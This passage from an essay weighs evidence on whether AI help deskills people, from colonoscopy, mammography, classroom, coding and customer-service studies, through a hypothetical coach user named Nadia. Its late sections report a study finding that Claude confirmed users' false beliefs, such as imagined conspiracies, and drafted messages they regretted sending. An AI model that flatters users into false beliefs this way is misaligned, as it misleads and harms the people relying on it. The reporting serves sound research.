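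On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres in the study used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that adjusting for age and sex would not capture. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may also have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the colonoscope, so they could not check whether any of them were rushing.

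The fall was also uneven. One centre started at 39.7 per cent and lost 12.1 points, while the two that started at around 22 per cent lost much less. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores, which are partly luck, to be followed by more ordinary ones. This may explain why the centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. It explains the overall fall less well, because nobody chose these centres for their high starting rates.

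On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier, even though AI added about 8 percentage points in the randomised trials. Something may have lowered detection on all days, such as a change in patients. But doctors who had become less careful might also do worse on AI days, because the software can only flag what the camera shows.

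Budzyń and colleagues instead use the same numbers to suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, those trials may have compared doctors using AI with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

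Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months. They had also used AI rather little, averaging about 39 colonoscopies each with it, not counting the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers excluded. A change of habit seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to help become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. A change of habit could be reversed faster than a loss of skill, because the doctors would still know what a flat adenoma looks like and would only need to start searching the edges of the picture again.

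### Taking AI away in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

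The inexperienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI and 39.5 per cent with it, a significant improvement. After the researchers took AI away, the rate was 36.3 per cent. That figure overstates how much of their gain the doctors kept, because the three of the seven who had started with the lowest rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the stronger doctors counted for more. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 1.03, with a range of 0.79 to 1.34.

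The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed. They were 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. Three of the six doctors had higher rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower rates.

Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement from AI to last after the software was removed, but it did not. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, the software nudged the inexperienced doctors without boosting them. It showed them where to look, and without it they were about as good at looking as they had been before they used it.

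The inexperienced doctors could still have lost some skill without it showing in their results. In the last phase, their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors in this trial found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so both changes should have raised the detection rate. The odds ratios of 1.03 and 0.93 do not correct for these differences. These doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have made up for some harm from AI.

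### Can both studies be right?

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| What they had to find | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When researchers tested them without AI | On days off, while they still used it on others | After they had stopped using it |
| AI colonoscopies per experienced doctor | About 39, plus some early ones | About 181 |
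| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The two ranges overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An effect of that size would fit both studies, and for doctors who start at about 28 per cent it would be a fall of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 0.69 and 0.93 about 7 per cent of the time.

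Given the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, at least for polyps of this size, but a loss of up to about 5 points is still possible. The fall in the Polish study is unlikely to be pure chance, but the suspended screening programme or a heavier workload could have caused it.

The studies' results could also differ because they measured different things. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas but about as many advanced ones, so any skill they lost may have been mainly in detecting small growths. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed much of such a loss. The Norwegian doctors also examined patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish study excluded.

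Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish doctors knew the AI would be back within days, while the Norwegian doctors had to manage without it for months. If AI makes doctors less watchful but leaves their skill intact, they might do worse on a day without it and recover once it is permanently removed. That would reconcile the results, although nobody has followed the same doctors through both situations.

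A continuous coach would put Nadia in the Polish doctors' position far more often than the Norwegians'. She rarely gives the coach up for months, but its battery runs out one Thursday and she is without it until evening. If her brother rings that afternoon and she has stopped watching her own temper because the coach usually monitors it, it hardly helps that she would recover after a month without the earpiece.

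A Japanese study tested much the same situation and found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to do well, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. This is some evidence against the Polish result, over a much longer period. But there was again no group of doctors who never used AI, and three years of ordinary practice could have masked a small loss.

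*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In the rooms without AI, doctors found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. However, the centre did not assign patients to rooms at random, so more of those with cancer may have been examined in the rooms without AI. If the suggestion is right, the detection rate could rise while the examination got worse, and a coach judged by how many harsh words it catches could fail Nadia in the same way.

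*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, grades the evidence for each claim. A claim is "demonstrated" if at least one randomised or prospective study with a suitable comparison supports it. It is only a "signal" if it rests on one study or on designs with several possible explanations. The claim that AI helps doctors find more adenomas is demonstrated, while the claim that they find fewer without it after routine use is a signal.

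Sánchez reports only one direct study of deskilling, the Polish one, and cites neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study. Adding them would not raise the grade, but it would make a large, lasting loss seem less likely. Still, as Sánchez points out, researchers usually design trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harm, so weak evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that the effect still needs confirmation.

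### When the AI is present and wrong

An experiment in which AI misleads doctors can reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It does not show that the doctors have lost a skill, because a radiologist who follows a bad suggestion may still read scans well alone. Detecting deskilling requires testing doctors without the tool.

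Sánchez describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

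| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Great | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so the difference in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions probably overstates how much the wrong ones harmed them compared with reading alone. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Still, even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

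An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British mammogram readers examined scans on which an AI had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it matters for coaching because a coach doesn't flag most messages. If it failed to flag a cruel one, Nadia might be less likely to notice than if she had no coach.

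In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. But AI can comment on every scan, whereas doctors ask colleagues only about the occasional hard case.

One trial shows that teaching people about AI isn't a sufficient remedy. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

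In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists were least swayed by wrong suggestions. If their skill protected them, this supports the critics' worry that people who lose a skill also become worse at recognizing bad advice. People who learn their job with AI might never become good at spotting bad advice.

### Doctors who learn with AI

Besides never-skilling, trainees who use AI from the start risk mis-skilling, which means learning something wrong from the tool. A trainee who has always had a box on the screen to show her where the polyps are may never learn to search the bowel systematically, which would be never-skilling. Spadaccini and colleagues report that current systems are less reliable at spotting serrated lesions, which are often flat and can also become cancerous. If she concludes from the missing boxes that these lesions are harmless, she has been mis-skilled.

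A trainee who never learned to search for polyps will probably miss many kinds and may know that she is struggling. One who has learned the AI's mistakes may do well overall but be confidently wrong about the same lesions as the software. Her average score might not reveal the problem, so her teachers would need to check which lesions she misses.

There is little direct evidence on mis-skilling in medicine. Sánchez cites a study in which experts assessed GPT-4's summaries of the typical causes and symptoms of 184 diseases. They judged 56 per cent good enough for teaching and 15.8 per cent inadequate. Current models are much better than GPT-4, and the study did not test whether any student learned a mistake from the summaries. But it shows how mis-skilling could start, since a student who doesn't yet know a disease would find it hard to spot a faulty summary of it.

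Never-skilling could be hard to see while the tool is running. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that detection software could be a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until someone takes it away. The inexperienced doctors in Norway offer a partial test. They did no worse after AI than before it, so they show no clear sign of deskilling. But they might have improved over those months without AI, in which case their lack of progress was a loss. Or they may already have levelled off, as trainees in another study did after their first 300 colonoscopies. Nobody can tell which, because the trial had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout. All of the doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it provides little evidence about complete beginners.

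Sánchez proposes a better test, in which randomly chosen training programmes would give doctors early access to AI and the others would not. Researchers would then compare how well the trainees reason without AI. The equivalent for Nadia's skills would be to follow teenagers who grow up with a coach and others who don't.

Never-skilling does not always turn out to matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

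These surgeons had learned another way to operate, and they still performed the operations themselves. A trainee who relies on AI to identify what she is looking at may not have learned any other way to identify it. Chehade's colleagues also benefited from tools that improved until they could handle emergencies as well as routine cases, and a trainee starting now cannot count on AI improving in the same way. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the same conference that clinicians already depend on the technology: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

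## Whether judgement and social skill fade in the same way

When a doctor misses a polyp or a pilot descends too early, someone can check the facts and identify the mistake. If Nadia sends her brother the calm message and he goes quiet for a week, she can't tell whether he is touched, hurt or busy, and she never learns how he would have responded to the angry one. People who know them both may disagree about whether she should have been calm. So the findings from navigation, flying and medicine may not apply to her.

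Unclear feedback could make the loss of skill worse. Suppose, in the toy model of practice, Nadia learned only a fifth as much from each message because she seldom finds out how it went. After she stopped using the coach, her skill would take almost four years to recover from 22 to 90, instead of about 40 weeks. If she wrote half of her messages herself, her skill would settle at 33 instead of 71.

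However, if feedback is that poor, years of ordinary quarrelling may have taught Nadia little, so she would have less skill to lose. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger. Most experiments that have tested people after taking a language model away concern maths, programming and essays, where answers are easier to grade.

### Tests after the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutor version of it. The tutor version had the correct solutions and the teachers'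 notes on common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints and not answers. These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

The students with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than those with only books. That is about 5 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. The tutor version did no detectable harm, but it brought no benefit that lasted until the exam.

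The plain chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the gap. When its reasoning was wrong on a practice problem, students did not fall significantly further behind on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch, and the most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?"

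The students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than their classmates, and those with the tutor version overestimated their exam results. A maths exam can correct such impressions, but Nadia has no comparable test of how well she understands her brother.

These students got less out of an hour's practice, rather than losing a skill they once had, and they took the exam straight afterwards. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that "much more work is needed" on long-term learning.

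Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library (a package of ready-made code) none of them had used before. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz without AI straight afterwards, this half scored about 4 points out of 27 lower than the others, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and they probably learned how to deal with them by having to fix them alone.

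Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The seven who only asked it about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent, and the four who kept asking it to find or fix their errors averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for the most help with errors may already have been struggling.

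Shen and Tamkin suspect that people would learn even less from tools that don't require them to ask a question, because working out what to ask makes them think about the task. Some participants spent several minutes on a single question. A continuous coach removes that step because it gives advice without being asked.

### The essay study

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three sessions while recording their brain activity. A third used a language model, a third used a search engine, and the rest used neither. The people with the language model showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas and were the worst at quoting from their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 people switched, with those who had used the model writing without it and those who had written unaided using it. The former AI users did not fully catch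 up, and Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that using AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

Only the fourth session tests people after the AI is taken away, and it is too small to support much of a conclusion. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. People in that session wrote on topics they had already covered, and no group repeated a topic with the same tool, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. The original paper also contradicts itself about which of the two switched groups quoted more accurately. People who used a search engine could quote from their essays about as well as those with no tool, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people build up more cognitive debt the more work they hand over.

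People may remember less of an AI-assisted essay simply because they wrote less of it. They also remember less of AI-assisted code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their program straight afterwards, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. This doesn't show that the AI users would write a worse program next time, but forgetting can itself be a problem. If Nadia promised her brother something last week in a sentence the coach wrote, he will expect her to remember it.

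### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

AI has also improved people's unassisted performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and a session with AI raised them by roughly a quarter more. The students took the test without AI, and those who had studied with it kept a smaller advantage a week later. Students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules in the first test, but their group still scored higher after the researchers excluded rule-breakers.

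*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial, by Contractor and Reyes, along with others that found harm. The gains in Contractor and Reyes's trial were concentrated among students who used the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI harmed later unassisted performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui gave students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

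The obvious explanation is that people learn only when they do the thinking themselves. Fan considers this a strong candidate but not an established one, because researchers have randomly assigned the type of AI help but not how much thinking people do with it. Making people do more of the work also doesn't always help. Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who got only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them, while a mixture of questions and direct advice led to the most revision. If a coach only asked Nadia questions, she might not act on them either.

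Most of these experiments tested people learning something new, so they are more relevant to a 15-year-old who gets a coach before her first serious quarrel than to Nadia, who has argued with her brother all her life.

### What customer-service agents did without their AI

The large study closest to live conversational coaching comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used data from 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI that monitored each chat and suggested replies in real time. Agents could ignore or edit the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 per cent.

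Customer service agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with the AI. The newest and least skilled gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Some of the AI's advice was about manner as well as content, such as showing more empathy or pausing to recap. Customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often.

Occasionally the AI failed for a few minutes or hours, and agents had to answer without it. They handled chats faster during these failures than before they ever had the AI, whereas dependence on it should have made them slower. They were hardly any faster when it failed a month after they got it, but noticeably faster after three months. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during failures, even after having the AI for months.

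Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the agents learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. Their earlier training consisted of brief weekly sessions in which a manager might tell them only that they needed to be quicker.

This counts against any general law that constant help makes people worse without it. Such a law would predict the greatest losses among the agents who relied on the AI most, but they were the ones who improved. The guidance hypothesis would also have predicted a decline, as would the toy model, because it assumes that Nadia learns nothing from the wordings she accepts. If each accepted wording taught her two-fifths as much as writing one herself, her skill would settle at 56 instead of 22 when the coach writes nine messages in ten.

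The evidence from these failures is narrow, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problem or stayed kind to the customer. The estimates are noisy and the failures were rare. The failures may also have coincided with unusual chats, since agents seem to have sped up more when the AI was down than when it was working. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* states that workers "continued to outperform" those who had never used the system, a stronger claim than data on speed can support. But three more months of experience probably don't explain all of the improvement, since the agents who ignored the AI had those months too.

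An average can also hide losses among the best agents, who followed more of the AI's suggestions over time even though the quality of their work fell slightly. If Nadia already handles her brother better than the coach would, she has less to learn from its suggestions and could pick up worse habits.

Customer service agents also get feedback that people don't get in family life. A customer usually answers at once, and the agent can see whether the problem is solved. Half of the chats were about payroll, tax or account access, so an agent could try the same phrase on one customer after another. Nadia can't test phrases this way because she has only one brother, and he remembers what she tried last time.

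### Practising with an AI

An AI can also play the other person in a conversation, which lets people practise without the risk of hurting anyone. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles at home or at work. Some got personalised feedback from an AI coach. Fan reports that this group improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about five-sixths of an untrained group. They did not all end up sounding alike.

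Participants said that they felt empathy, but they systematically failed to express it. They had evidently not learned how from ordinary life, perhaps because people rarely tell a friend that his words didn't comfort them. This fits the suspicion that people learn little from practice without clear feedback, and it suggests that a coach's feedback could be more useful in social life than in subjects where people already find out how well they did.

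All 2,904 conversations were with language models, so they don't show whether anyone got better at comforting a friend. A smaller trial by Omar Shaikh and colleagues in 2024 tested conflict skills with a real person. Some of its 40 participants rehearsed arguments with a simulated opponent and got feedback, while others studied the same theory from lecture material. Then, without AI help, they all had a staged conflict with someone working for the researchers. Those who had rehearsed used 67 per cent fewer escalating tactics than the others and about twice as many cooperative ones. However, it is much easier to stay calm in a staged dispute with a stranger than in a quarrel with a brother.

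Catalin Voss and colleagues tested live help in 2019 with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Some wore smart glasses that signalled to them which emotion a relative's face showed as they looked at it. They used the glasses at home for about 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks. They improved more on a standard measure of everyday social skills than the children who had only their usual therapy. The other three main measures showed no significant difference. The measure that improved relies on reports from parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses.

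These trials give some reason to think that AI can build social skills that people use with other people. But they all used short training sessions, not a coach that runs all day. No study yet seems to have given people a live social coach for a year or more and then tested them without it. We therefore don't know whether Nadia would become better or worse at dealing with her brother.

### Moral skill and practice

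In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that a loss of this kind could affect people's character. Vallor starts from Aristotle, who held that people become fair or brave by doing fair or brave things, as builders learn by building. On this view, being good takes skill as well as good intentions. People have to notice when a friend is upset, judge how much to say and choose the right moment, and they learn to do this through practice. If machines take over the situations in which people get that practice, people may keep their good intentions but lack the skill to act on them. Vallor calls this "moral deskilling", by analogy with the way factory machines made craft skills unnecessary.

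One of Vallor's examples is a robot that looks after elderly people. A son who leaves his mother's care to it avoids exhausting work, but he misses the chance to become more patient and to learn what she needs. Vallor does not think this loss is inevitable, and argues that technology could also help people develop moral skills.

The empathy trial supports one part of this argument, because its participants had the right feelings but still lacked the skill. The assumption that removing practice makes people worse is weaker, because, as Aristotle himself pointed out, people also become bad builders by building badly. Twenty years of slammed doors may have made Nadia very good at hurting her brother, and a coach that interrupts the habit might teach her more than another twenty years without one. Vallor's argument is therefore more convincing when coaching replaces practice that was going well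 or never had a chance to begin.

### Which losses matter

Some skills matter only for their results. To test whether a skill is one of these, we can imagine a tool that does the job equally well, never fails and serves only its user. If someone relying on that tool would miss out on nothing, losing the skill matters only because real tools are worse than the imagined one. Working out the running costs of a fridge is clearly a skill of this kind, and for most people, finding the way to a dentist is too.

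Other skills are part of governing oneself, such as noticing what one feels, weighing reasons and asking whether one really wants what one is about to do. Even a perfect tool can't replace these, because one governs oneself partly by using them. The wearers of the Whispering Earring had excellent results but had lost some of their ability to govern themselves.

Noticing one's feelings is a hard case for this distinction, because a wristband might detect Nadia's anger before she does. There is nothing wrong with learning about her anger this way. Friends tell us we are in a bad mood, and we stop and find that they are right, or that we are only hungry. But Nadia would lose something if she could no longer check and knew her anger only from the device's reading, because she would then have to trust the device about which motives she was endorsing.

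The same device could increase the autonomy of someone who has always found it hard to identify her feelings. She has little of that skill to lose, and a prompt might give her something to reflect on that she would otherwise miss.

When Nadia chooses a restaurant, almost all that matters is whether she enjoys it. If the coach reliably finds places she likes, she loses little by never choosing one again. She would lose more if she could no longer tell what she liked, because she would then accept a recommendation that someone had paid for as readily as a good one.

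Remembering names is less simple. At a conference, hearing a name through the earpiece serves the same purpose as reading it on a badge. But people often remember our names because they paid attention to us, which is partly why we are pleased when they do. With the coach's help, Nadia could greet all her neighbours' children by name without having taken an interest in any of them. Paying attention to other people is neither part of governing oneself nor valuable only for its results, so the division into two kinds of skill is incomplete. Many of Vallor's moral skills also fall outside it.

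Apologising involves several skills. Nadia has to realise that she did something wrong, understand what it meant to her brother, decide to apologise and find the words. If the coach only finds the words, she loses about as much as someone who buys a card with a verse in it. If it also judges for her that she was wrong and should apologise, her "I'm sorry" expresses a judgement she hasn't made. And if she lost the ability to make that judgement, she couldn't tell which apologies she owed. She might then apologise, at the coach's prompting, for telling her brother that their mother had waited in for him all afternoon, even though he needed to know.

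## What happens to people who follow AI advice about their lives

If Nadia's coach prompts her to apologise for telling her brother something he needed to hear, and she does, she acts against her own values. Critics expect coaching to cause many such acts, while defenders expect it to prevent more than it causes. Researchers have begun to measure the effects of following AI advice, but mostly with chatbots that people consult rather than coaches that offer advice unprompted.

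### False beliefs, borrowed judgements and unwanted acts

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) set out to measure "situational disempowerment". An exchange with an AI disempowers someone in this sense if it pushes her towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not her own, or actions that go against her values. "Situational" here means that the number of options she has doesn't count. A patient with a fatal illness has few options, but she can still understand her illness and choose according to what matters to her.

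Nadia's coach could affect her beliefs, her values or her actions. It might convince her that her brother cancelled to go to a party when he was at work. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but persuade her that peace matters more than honesty, a view she had never held. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, in a hurry, send a message the coach wrote that doesn't say what she thinks.

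This idea is broader than autonomy because it includes false beliefs. On an endorsement account, Nadia can be fully autonomous even if she is wrong about where her brother was. Sharma and colleagues include false beliefs because they can also lead a person to do things she regrets.

They do not count deskilling as disempowering in itself. In their view, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost no power. Losing a skill disempowers her only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. Nadia could keep every skill she has and still pick up a false belief in one evening, so the evidence on pilots and doctors who perform colonoscopies can't settle whether coached people act by their own values.

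### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient. The doctor could easily lead the patient astray, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, a user who asks an AI to decide who is right in a quarrel creates the potential for harm, even if the AI gives the answer she would have reached herself. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

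The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were much more common. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases was highest, at about 8 per cent, for relationships and lifestyle, the topic that includes Nadia's quarrel with her brother. It was about 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development.

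Signs of actual harm were rarer. The rating model found people who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and people who had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. It found no one who had taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own, but someone who had might never notice or mention it.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the AI. But rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings, but this check is too loose to rule out errors of that size.

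The first two authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic and were studying their own employer's product. Anthropic has an interest in low rates, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same private conversations. But the results are not flattering, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants, which may have quite different rates.

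### Messages people wished they had not sent

In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users word for word, including the emojis, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It also told users to wait three or four hours before replying and estimated their chances of success. The users sent the messages with few or no changes and immediately returned to ask what to say next.

The researchers describe about 50 cases in which users sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many said they regretted it immediately. The summaries include the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages made a conflict worse or led the other person to block the sender.

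These cases show that the harm critics fear happens. They can't show whether AI advice does more harm than good, because the study looked only for harm. The researchers had no category for Claude talking someone out of sending an angry message, as Nadia's coach did on the bus.

People who had adopted false beliefs mostly did not regret them. With the AI's encouragement, some had come to believe that others were conspiring against them, and so had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most of them still believed this when the conversation ended. The AI seldom invented the false belief. More often, a user proposed an idea and asked the AI to confirm it, the AI did, and the user built on the answer. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which is also what Nadia most often has to guess about her brother.

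Regret is therefore a better sign of wrong words than of wrong beliefs. If Nadia wrongly believes that her brother went to a party, she may stand by her angry message for years. This is a problem for Forethought's guardian angel, which aims for what users will later endorse, and for Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to judge advice partly by whether people regret it.

Users' ratings of their conversations follow the same pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, which matters because companies use such ratings in training. The share was below average when people had actually acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers.

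In these rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. People were asking more about risky topics, but the rate rose within those topics too. Anthropic released two new models at about that time, yet the increase continued gradually for months. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

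### Twenty minutes of advice, and three weeks later

To find out whether advice changes what people do, researchers have to assign it at random and check on people later. Britain's AI Security Institute did this in a trial with 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, describe nine groups. In eight of them, people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three choices:

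- whether or not the AI's instructions stressed safety;
- whether it gave concrete steps or general advice;
- whether or not it had the person's details and questionnaire answers.

The ninth group talked to the AI about their hobbies. The researchers measured everyone's well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later.

At the last check, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal matter with the AI said they had followed its advice. Giving the AI personal details raised this share only slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. In the group that discussed hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed its advice. Much of the 75.6 per cent may therefore reflect people's general willingness to try a suggestion, or to tell researchers they have.

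People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the AI's advice.

People who discussed a personal matter with the AI did not end up noticeably happier than those who chatted about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who ignored it. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are both more likely to take advice and more likely to feel better. The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the AI at all made a difference.

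Critics worry that people so readily acted on the advice of a system they had talked to for 20 minutes. But people can follow advice without giving up their judgement, and most of the advice was probably sensible. The researchers blocked replies that their software flagged as harmful, and estimated that these would otherwise have reached fewer than 1 per cent of participants. They did not ask whether people had acted in line with their own values.

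The trial also gives little support to defenders of AI coaching. It detected that the AI influenced people, but not that they benefited. If people decide much worse than they could, as Forethought believes, good advice should leave them better off. One conversation may be too little for that, and a coach would have many more chances to help. But repeated conversations would multiply the coach's influence as well as any benefit.

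### Advice that takes the user's side

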